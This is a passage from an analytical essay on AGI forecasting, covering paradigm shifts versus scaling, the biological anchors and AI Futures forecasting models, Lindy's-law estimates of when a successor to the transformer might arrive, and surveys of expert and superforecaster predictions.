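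In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau". Chess engines keep getting better, he wrote, but no amount of improvement at chess would let them take over the world. Language models may likewise keep improving at many things while always remaining bad at others that matter. This claim is harder to test because it is compatible with every rising trend so far. A capabilities index built from tests that language models can improve on would keep rising even if he were right. His most concrete test is whether an AI system could write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

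### Why a new paradigm might arrive slowly

A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a different paradigm is possible but disputes that it would arrive suddenly. Like Christiano, the commenter expects weaker versions to come first. People could combine these with language models, so the first benefits might appear as ordinary progress on existing trends. A new method could also learn by imitation, even if the brain rarely learns that way, and this would make early versions more useful and attract investment sooner.

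The commenter also doubts that a simple core means quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but today's systems took many years of research. Chess and Go programs took years to improve from the level of ordinary players to that of champions.

The commenter roughly estimates that, in Go, a tenfold increase in training compute raised AlphaZero's skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would then take 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI in general, the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when systems are matching top humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 40,000 times the compute.

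Even this wouldn't necessarily slow the shift. If a skilled system needed Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 operations, 40,000 times as much would be 8 × 10^26, less than twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A large AI company could run that immediately. But the commenter thinks the first useful version might be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. Another commenter puts the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, so that version would need about 3 × 10^26, already close to the largest known training run. Further progress would then have to wait for better algorithms or more chips. The speed of the shift therefore depends largely on how efficient the method is when it first becomes useful, which nobody can measure in advance.

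Byrnes replies that a slow transition needs a specific bottleneck that lets early versions do impressive things but keeps them below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one, and expects that once researchers understand the brain in outline, they would quickly fill in the details from some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. The commenter finds this possible but unlikely. The case for a slower transition seems stronger here, because complex technologies have usually needed long refinement after the main idea was known. But it is a weaker reason to rule out Byrnes's scenario, since it depends on the early versions being visible and on someone choosing to develop them.

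### The case that evolutions are enough

Sceptics have repeatedly said that language models would never have certain abilities, and have often been wrong. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no model trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Within about a year, ChatGPT could explain it. He also argued that because a model generates one token after another, the chance that its answer remains correct falls exponentially with length. Reasoning models now write very long answers, partly because they learned to correct their own mistakes.

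Genewein and colleagues give examples from 2026 that would have seemed out of reach a few years earlier. AI systems translated Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Both jobs require a system to keep track of a long series of dependent steps, and critics had described this as a basic weakness of such systems.

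This record shows that a plausible theoretical reason why a transformer cannot do something is poor evidence that a larger, better-trained one won't. It doesn't prove that every remaining gap will close. People remember the predictions that failed, and nobody has a complete list of the abilities critics said would stay missing. Several gaps, such as learning continually from a small amount of experience, have also narrowed less than test scores have risen.

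The alternatives have little evidence in their favour at large scale. RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which replace attention with other mechanisms, have roughly matched transformers without clearly beating them. This may be because architecture matters little and most of the gains come from scaling, or because all these networks share a limitation, since they learn in the same way from the same kind of data. Both explanations fit the evidence so far, but only the second leaves much room for a paradigm shift. None of the more radical proposals has had nearly as much compute or engineering effort as a frontier language model, so their lack of success is weaker evidence against them than it seems.

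Partial solutions also have a commercial advantage. A developer that adds a memory system or a world model to a strong language model can sell the result immediately, while a company that starts over must first catch up. If partial solutions keep removing the most serious weaknesses, a better paradigm might arrive late because few customers need it.

### The companies betting on alternatives

Investors have put substantial sums behind the other view. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The company had only about a dozen researchers, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and would not have a product in three months. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported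 from a conference in July that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, when investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion. It has disclosed very little about its method. Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says the field has returned to an "age of research", though with much bigger computers.

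Investors have also funded start-ups that simulate the physical world. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reports that Odyssey raised €267 million from backers including Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD. Some researchers are also turning to this work. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who, in his eighth year of studying language models, began to feel he was hitting a dead end.

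Investors may fund an idea that they think has only a small chance of paying off. LeBrun himself predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. Nvidia backs AMI Labs and Odyssey but also sells chips to the companies that scale language models, so its investments are weak evidence of which approach it expects to succeed.

Published results would be better evidence, but they may be slow to appear. AMI Labs said it would prioritize releasing its code. But in September, TechCrunch described world-model companies in general as secretive, according to ClawBeat's summary, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). V-JEPA 2, the strongest public demonstration of LeCun's approach, dates from his time at Meta.

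### The wager on the transformer

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on January 1, 2027. In November 2025, 19 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance at 98 percent (*Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, 2024). Traders on Manifold were less sure, putting it at 64 percent in April 2026 (*Is attention all you need?*).

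Some of this gap may come from uncertainty about what counts as transformer-like. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the frontier models released in 2025 use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. According to a trader on Manifold, Rush said that such a model counts as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combine attention with state-space layers that carry a compact memory forward. These hybrids are harder to classify, particularly because researchers proved in 2024 that attention and state-space models are mathematically two ways of describing the same computation.

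With less than three months left, a transformer-like winner seems very likely. That would count against predictions of a new architecture by now, but it would barely weaken Sutton's or Byrnes's argument, which is mainly about how a system learns. One trader gave up a bet against transformers because they believed researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If that work eventually replaced pretraining, the field could go through a paradigm shift while still using transformers.

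## Forecasting models and how they handle discontinuities

The bet on the transformer has a fixed end date and a fairly clear question, but forecasting when AGI will arrive requires estimating how much further AI must improve and how quickly it will. Quantitative forecasts usually measure both in compute or task length and assume that progress follows a smooth curve. A paradigm shift could change how much improvement is needed or how fast it happens, and a phase transition could cause a sudden jump in the curve, but few models have a parameter for either event.

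### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020 was the landmark forecast of the early 2020s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blog's author, Scott Alexander. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train an AI whose impact matched that of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew this figure, so she took a weighted average of guesses based on biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and another from all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She then asked when a developer would have enough:

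C(t) × A(t) ≥ R

C is the compute available for a training run in year t, A is the gain from better algorithms since 2020, and R is the requirement. Her median date was around 2050.

Cotra considered paradigm shifts, distinguishing the steady improvement of algorithms from "breakthrough" progress, which could make a nearly impossible training run feasible. But she wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She based her estimate of steady progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at labelling photographs had halved about every 16 months. She expected slower gains on something as broad as transformative AI, so she lowered the rate. By Alexander's figures, she settled on 30 percent a year, which is a halving time of about 32 months.

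Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. In Alexander's account, he distrusted the anchors and expected a paradigm shift that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920. Such a shift would replace R in the formula with an unrelated number. For example, if Byrnes is right that a brain-like system needs about 2 × 10^22 operations, the requirement is lower than the roughly 10^23 that GPT-3 had already used by 2020. The date would then depend on when someone finds the algorithm, and growth in compute would be of little help in predicting it.

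Yudkowsky also argued that this made Cotra's dates too late. If deep learning needed until the 2050s to reach AGI, researchers would have three decades to find something better, and they probably would. AGI should therefore arrive before then, whether or not deep learning was enough.

### How the forecast fared

Alexander now considers a median in the 2050s implausible, and he attributes the error mostly to Cotra's estimate of growth in effective compute. Cotra expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it has grown by a factor of 10.7, largely because algorithms improved by a factor of about 3 a year instead of 1.3. Alexander estimates that effective compute must increase by about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. Correcting only the algorithmic rate would reduce the 22 years to 13.

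A reader of the review suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that she would have adjusted something else if the rate of algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten comments that Cotra had used the only study of its kind. That isn't quite right, since she also cited a 2013 study by Grace, but its halving times of 13 to 36 months would not have led her to a faster rate.

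Alexander says that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has occurred. He sees two changes of trend in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, and thinks the second is too small to qualify. But the years since 2020 are too few to provide much evidence. If shifts came at random, once every 16 years on average, there would be a 69 percent chance of seeing none in six years.

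The missed growth rate is also a reason to be cautious about the models that followed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had criticized Cotra's model for treating algorithmic efficiency as a single fixed value instead of a distribution that changes over time. A fixed value cannot account for a breakthrough or for a decade without one.

### Effective compute and averaged breakthroughs

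Later forecasting models kept effective compute as their central quantity. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two AI models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match the newer model using the algorithms available when the older one was built. This works if the old algorithms could have matched the newer model with enough compute. If no amount would have been enough, the growth is infinite or undefined. Such cases already exist in small experiments, including the one-layer transformers that never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were.

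Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is a simple forecasting model that combines a compute requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, investment, and the supply and cost of compute. Its default settings give a high chance of transformative AI by 2050, though Epoch AI says this is not its considered view.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, as summarized in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), adds feedback from AI to AI research. Davidson took the compute requirement from biological anchors and split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. He then estimated the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks and one that can do them all. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and AI can take over still more. The model originally gave a median in the early 2040s. With newer data on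 compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson's gap is one of the few inputs a forecaster could use to represent something like a phase transition. If effective compute grows tenfold a year without any feedback, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross, while a tenfold gap takes one. A very small gap means that AI goes from helping with research to doing all of it almost at once. But the chosen gap can only be a general guess about how tightly the thresholds for different tasks cluster, and it doesn't identify which ability comes last.

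Paradigm shifts enter these models through the rate of algorithmic progress. Researchers usually estimate that rate from a period that included breakthroughs and then project it forward, which assumes that future breakthroughs will be as frequent and as large. This assumption can greatly affect the forecast. Suppose algorithms improved threefold a year for ten years, about 59,000-fold in all, and one breakthrough supplied a factor of 100. The remaining gain is 590-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

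Extrapolating the average gives a forecast of 27-fold progress over the next three years. If breakthroughs come at random once a decade, there is a 74 percent chance that none comes in those three years. Progress is then only about 7-fold, and the forecast is too high by a factor of 4. If one does come, progress is about 680-fold, and the forecast is too low by a factor of 25. The average is a better guide over several decades, but most current forecasts of AGI don't extend that far.

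The average rate of past gains is a reasonable guide even to the next few years if those gains came from many small improvements, as Genewein and colleagues believe, but not if most of them came from the transformer, as Gundlach's group argues.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people. The AI Futures Project, which published it, also built a model of how quickly this could happen. For each gap between two milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help, and then simulated how much AI assistance would shorten that time. The estimates of human research time therefore implicitly include any paradigm shift needed to cross a gap. Someone who believes a milestone requires a discovery nobody knows how to make should estimate a much longer and more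 uncertain time for reaching it.

In one version of that model, with median settings, AI matches the best human coders in January 2027. In the AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, the date is December 2031. About two years of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. For the new model, the forecasters extrapolate the METR time horizon, guess what horizon would be enough to automate all of a leading project's coding, and then simulate how AI also takes over choosing research directions.

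With its median settings, AI 2027's model also assumed that each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed after that would take about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, any number of doublings would fit within about 3.3 years (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …). In the newer model's median case, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if better choice of research directions were the only source of progress. The doublings still get faster in 38 percent of simulations. Progress can therefore look like a sudden jump from outside without any single breakthrough or threshold.

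The most influential assumption about the years before full automation is that each doubling of the time horizon will need less additional effective compute than the last. The forecasters reason that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite. METR (2026) agrees that there is a good argument for this assumption, but warns that the forecast is highly sensitive to exactly how the growth accelerates and that there is little data on that acceleration.

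A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the forecast is to the rate at which doubling times shrink. Suppose effective compute grows steadily and the next doubling of the time horizon takes 5 months. If each later doubling takes 95 percent as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100 months, a little over eight years. At 90 percent, it takes 50 months. At 100 percent, the horizon never becomes infinite. Yet the fourth doubling would take 4.3 months at 95 percent and 3.6 months at 90 percent, a difference of about three weeks, which is too small to detect in METR's data.

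Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, reports that replacing accelerating growth with plain exponential growth moves his date for automated coding from about 2029 to 2034. He also asks whether the model should represent new paradigms as a yearly chance that the slope changes, which the published version doesn't do. A 10 percent yearly chance would mean a 41 percent chance of at least one change within five years.

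An informal forum post, *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, comes closer to doing so. Lines with a breakpoint fitted METR's data better than a straight line or a smooth curve, even after a penalty for extra parameters. The post also draws a scenario in which a second acceleration as large as that of early 2024 arrives in 2029. This illustrates what such a jump would look like, but the data don't support 2029 over any other year.

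Kokotajlo considers continual learning and learning from few examples the most plausible limits of the current paradigm. He thinks AI may be able to automate AI research without these abilities, and expects it to produce the missing paradigm shifts soon afterwards. Sutton and Byrnes think a paradigm shift has to come before AI research can be automated. They disagree with Kokotajlo mainly about whether good AI research requires the missing abilities.

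The model also leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and it has no separate limits on data, which it assumes will grow more useful in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. He also used his own judgement to move the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

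### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

If compute growth slows around 2028, forecasts that extend the time horizon by date will be too early. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated by how much. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is again C × A.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so A depends on the compute available for them. New ideas may also get harder to find. With steady growth in experimental compute, A settles into steady growth too, at a rate proportional to that of compute.
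3. From 2019 to 2025, both compute and the time horizon grew at roughly constant rates. This fits a power law, in which each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.
4. The two growth rates are therefore proportional:

growth of log Y = c × growth of log compute

If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon. The researchers estimated c from OpenAI's record and combined it with OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth slows after about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period.

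The power law fitted two families of models well, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. On logarithmic axes, the trend levelled off slightly at the top. If that levelling is real, the delays get longer, and a week-long horizon would come seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the forecasting model changes little, as halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45 percent.

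This model includes neither route past the limits of scaling. Its power law has no thresholds, so it excludes phase transitions. It treats breakthroughs only as a steady product of experiments, so it also excludes a paradigm shift that comes from a new idea and little compute. Whitfill and colleagues also say that the model excludes AI research that speeds itself up through software alone, and that the relationship is not guaranteed to hold after 2025.

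There is some evidence that c can change. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out that horizon growth rose from about threefold to tenfold a year without faster growth in compute costs. On a logarithmic scale, that roughly doubles c. If the doubling lasted, it would offset a halving of compute growth, which is what a new method would have to do to make up for a slowdown.

If the speed-up from reinforcement learning is temporary, as the post predicts, two years of it would still leave horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend, or roughly two years ahead of it. Another post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, suggests the one-time gain could be less than a year if the acceleration ends soon. Either way, a forecaster who fitted c only to data from 2024 and 2025 would treat a temporary speed-up as permanent.

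### How long until the next paradigm?

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) directly estimates when paradigm shifts will happen. Alexander was replying to people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more.

To derive it, suppose we are looking at a paradigm at a random moment in its life, so that every value for the share of its life already past is equally likely. It ends within the next s years only if its total life is shorter than t + s, which means that the share already past is more than t/(t + s). The chance of this is:

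P = s/(t + s)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of a successor is 3/12, or 25 percent, within three years, and 9/18, or 50 percent, within nine. Alexander points out that three years is about as soon as many people expect AGI from language models alone. Even someone sure that a new paradigm is necessary should therefore not assume that AGI is decades away.

His list of landmarks includes several other dates from which one could start counting:

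| Last shift | Years by 2026 | Successor within 3 years | Within 9 years | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 5% | 13% | 2085 |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 36% | 2042 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 50% | 2035 |
| Chatbots tuned on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 43% | 69% | 2030 |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 82% | 2028 |

The estimated probability of a shift in the next three years ranges from 5 to 60 percent, depending on how large a change counts as one. Under a strict test, which requires replacing the core architecture or learning procedure, the changes in the last two rows are evolutions. They are also the least useful for Alexander's purpose, because critics such as Marcus and LeCun have already seen them and do not think they were enough. LeCun objects to language models, so 2017 is a fair starting point for him. Byrnes wants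 a different learning algorithm altogether, so 2010 or even 1967 is a closer match for him.

The calculation also counts any successor, including one that doesn't lead to AGI. If only one new paradigm in three supplied what is missing, the chance of getting one that did would fall from 25 percent to about 8 percent. The calculation also assumes that the current paradigm's age is known. The transformer's importance became clear only gradually, so its successor could already exist in a little-read paper.

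Alexander thinks Lindy's law gives too late a date because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly. If the paradigm's age is measured in research effort, and effort doubles every three years, the next 2.7 years of work will equal all the work since 2017. The date for a 50 percent chance then moves from 2035 to late 2028. But a field's remaining problems also tend to get harder as it grows, and Alexander himself says these effects usually cancel out, leaving the time between advances about constant. Counting in calendar years is therefore more cautious.

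### Would progress resume at the old rate?

Alexander's second claim is bolder. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading laboratories try proposals they already have, and he expects progress to then resume at the same rate. If he is right, the best forecast is to extend the current trend, whether or not language models themselves lead to AGI.

The nearest precedent, the arrival of reasoning models, partly supports him. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index didn't visibly pause, but its pace roughly doubled, so the old rate was a poor forecast. The shift was also an easy one, because developers could build on networks they had already pretrained.

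For progress to resume as Alexander expects, the new method must match the best existing models at a compute budget that developers can already afford. Suppose it needs 30 times as much compute as the largest existing run. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers will reach that level in about two years. If growth has slowed to 2.5-fold, they will need nearly four. Alexander says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which laboratories would not have to repeat. That assumption is reasonable for a method that suits existing chips and data centres, but less so for one that needs different hardware.

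For progress to continue at the same rate, the new method must also gain as much from each further increase in compute as the old one did, which isn't guaranteed. Progress would accelerate if the new method gained more, and would jump once and then be slow if it gained less. If laboratories turn to new paradigms only when the old one fails, as Alexander expects, growth in compute may already be slowing for financial reasons, and even an equally good method would then produce slower progress per year. Continuation at the same rate is a sensible middle case, but the range around it should be wide.

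### Whether a shift can be forecast at all

Genewein and colleagues take almost the opposite view from Alexander. They consider true paradigm shifts and their effects nearly impossible to predict, but they don't think the possibility of one should be dismissed. They suggest studying the limits of intelligence in ways that don't depend on any particular paradigm, which would at least put bounds on what a shift could do.

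The two positions are partly about different things. Someone could estimate how often paradigms change without knowing what the next one will be, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down in a year without knowing which ones. But the insurer has records of thousands of fires, while Alexander's formula uses a single interval that hasn't ended yet, and his list has six entries over about seventy years.

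Other ways of counting don't narrow the range much. One strict shift in the 16 years since 2010 suggests a 17 percent chance of another within three years. Counting all three later landmarks on the list raises this to 43 percent. These estimates are good enough to reject both the claim that a new paradigm is certainly decades away and the claim that one will certainly arrive in time to rescue a failing trend. They are too uncertain to support a particular date. They also don't measure how large the effect would be, so Genewein's group seems to be right on that point.

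### Why models seldom include hidden phase transitions

Forecasters can at least count past paradigm shifts. A hidden phase transition above the scale of today's largest models has left no trace in the data forecasters use, so they have no reason to prefer a curve with a later step to a simpler, smooth one. To add the step, they would have to invent its probability, the scale at which it occurs and its size.

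Combined measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can also hide a threshold, and so can averaging simulations. Suppose a forecaster runs 1,000 simulations, each with an abrupt jump at a randomly chosen level of compute. The average path rises smoothly, so a reader who sees only the average would think the model predicts gradual progress.

The biological anchors model includes something close to a threshold in its requirement R, the single level of effective compute at which transformative AI becomes possible. Cotra spread her uncertainty about R over many powers of ten. But the model has no thresholds below R, and it leaves open whether abilities would improve gradually as developers approached R or appear only when they reached it.

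One commenter on Astral Codex Ten would put more effort into predicting new kinds of phenomena than into attaching numbers to ones already described. This approach suits phase transitions well, because developers can test for a named ability that might appear suddenly even if nobody can say when, which makes such a forecast much more useful to them than a date with no ability attached.

### Combining scenarios

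A forecaster can include both routes in a mixture, which is a set of scenarios with a probability for each. People already do this informally. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that some people inside AI laboratories used to describe their AGI forecasts as having two peaks. They expected AGI either during the current rapid growth in compute or, if that growth ended first, only after many years of slower improvement. In the comments on his review, Alexander suggested a simpler mixture, with equal chances that AI progress would be slower than the trend, on it or faster than it. He read this as a 66 percent chance of AGI within five to ten years. A critic replied that this mixture ignored the possibility that the whole basis of the trend was wrong.

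Forecasting models need different variables to time the two routes. The chance of a paradigm shift depends mostly on how much time and effort researchers spend looking for one, while the chance of crossing a hidden threshold depends on how many more orders of magnitude developers add to effective compute. Slower compute growth therefore delays a phase transition directly, but it delays a paradigm shift only if the search needs a lot of compute. It might even bring a paradigm shift forward by giving laboratories a reason to look for one.

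Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AGI under current methods needs a million times today's effective compute, and the question is whether AGI will arrive within eight years.

1. With a probability of 40 percent, effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year and reaches the target in six years.
2. With a probability of 60 percent, growth slows to threefold a year. Reaching the target then takes 12.6 years, so it comes too late unless one of the two routes helps.
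3. Under Lindy's law, the chance of a successor to the transformer within eight years is 8/17, or 47 percent. If one successor in four arrives early enough and is good enough to close the gap, this route has a 12 percent chance of success.
4. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a hidden threshold for AGI lies somewhere in the six powers of ten before the target, with every position equally likely. Slow growth covers 3.8 of those six in eight years, which gives a 6 percent chance of crossing it.

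If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in the slow scenario is about 17 percent, which raises the total probability from 40 percent to about 50. The routes matter here, but less than whether compute keeps growing.

The result depends most on the guess that one successor in four is good enough. If every successor were good enough, the total would be about 70 percent. A forecaster can see this kind of dependence in a mixture but not in a single growth rate, and can also see which evidence to watch for. A new method that scales better than the transformer in public tests should raise the probability in the third step, while another tenfold increase in compute without a jump should slightly lower the probability in the fourth.

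A single median is a poor summary of such a mixture. If half the probability lies before 2032 and the rest after 2040, the median falls at the edge of a period in which the forecaster expects almost nothing to happen. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts with exponential growth, where uncertainty widens so quickly that the mean or median may be of little use for decisions. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* describes organizing their own report around a flowchart of possible pathways and how to respond to events along each. This approach omits precise dates but keeps the information a planner would need if either kind of discontinuity occurred.

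## Expert surveys and forecasters' track record

Trend lines don't show how likely current methods are to be enough to reach AGI, so a forecaster who combines scenarios has to judge that probability. Several organizations have surveyed AI researchers and experienced forecasters. Many respondents doubt that scaling alone will lead to AGI, but they disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Forecasts of AI test scores, which can be checked sooner, have more often been too low than too high.

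### The AAAI survey

The most quoted result comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, for a report published in March 2025. When asked about the chances that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76 percent of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (AAAI, 2025). Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students.

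The 76 percent may not apply to all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76 percent represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

The result also gives no information about timing. Someone who expected a better architecture within a year and someone who expected AGI to take a century could both have answered "very unlikely". It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. Work on the report ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model during that period. Respondents may have disagreed about whether reasoning training was a current approach or something new. A person who thought language models needed only a better memory could also have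 agreed that scaling alone would fail.

The press drew broader conclusions. Fortune (2025) took the result as support for LeCun's view that simply scaling up language models won't produce human-level AI. Brodsky's IBM article *Beyond big models* reported that most respondents thought deep learning alone was not enough, a stronger claim than the one they were asked about.

Another question in the survey gives Brodsky's version some support. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. That view looks dated now that reasoning models have earned gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without explicit logic, though other kinds of reasoning may still need symbolic techniques.

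### Dates for AGI

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 round, which asked when AI would reach human-level capabilities and how fast it was likely to progress. AI Impacts sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, shows how much such dates depend on wording. Assuming that science continued without disruption, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

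The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the round of April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to meet two conditions:

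- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date for agreement was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall chance of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, reaching 50 percent in the late 2050s. The standard is demanding, since a system that could do AI research on its own but failed at one office job wouldn't qualify.

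Asking what other panelists will say makes a question easier to score but harder to interpret. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025) criticized the institute for reporting answers to an earlier question as ordinary probabilities. That question asked what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would fall exactly between two descriptions might predict an even split, which would look like a 50 percent chance of each. The institute corrected its wording but said its main findings still held. The 2026 AGI question has less of this problem because it asks for a probability, though the answer still depends on whether panelists would recognize AGI.

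The panel's experts also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the variation in forecasts came about equally from disagreement between experts and from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

The 2026 round also included a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is more relevant to paradigm shifts. The dates alone don't show whether experts think a new method is needed. An expert could choose 2050 because they expect scaling to be slow or because they expect researchers to need decades to find a new method.

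### Explicit odds on a new paradigm

The commenter who debated Byrnes in 2025 over how suddenly a brain-like algorithm might arrive gave a more direct estimate. Assuming AGI arrived before 2035, the commenter gave a 65 percent chance that language models would basically scale to AGI, or to full automation of AI research, and be the key paradigm. The estimate explicitly included reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. The commenter had not thought it through and could imagine revising it to anywhere between 30 and 90 percent.

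The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 65 percent is conditional on AGI arriving by 2035, which is more likely if current methods work. Someone who accepts that figure but sees only a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2035 would give a 13 percent chance that language models lead to AGI by then. If they also thought language models had little chance after 2035, they could consistently have answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey.

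The same commenter estimated a 10 percent chance that, before AI could fully automate AI research, a paradigm shift or another sudden algorithmic advance would cause a jump worth at least two years of AI progress, or perhaps 400 times the effective compute. They gave a 20 percent chance of such a jump at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence. They thought many people working on AI safety underrated this possibility.

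Another participant would move the cutoff from 2035 to 2030 or 2032, because growth in compute must slow and new text will run short by about then. If language models have not automated AI research by that point, this participant would take it as strong evidence that progress needs a new paradigm.

### Forecasts that can be checked

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but the dates of some shorter-term forecasts by similar groups have passed. In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. One benchmark was MATH, which his group had created from high-school competition problems. The best model at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. According to *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), the forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022, and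 a little over 50 percent by 2025. On the first of those dates, Google announced a model that scored 50.3 percent.

Progress on the MMLU exam was also far faster than the forecasters predicted. Performance on a video benchmark improved somewhat faster than they expected, and recognition of images altered to fool the network improved somewhat more slowly. Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters. At least one had told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were too far beyond existing models.

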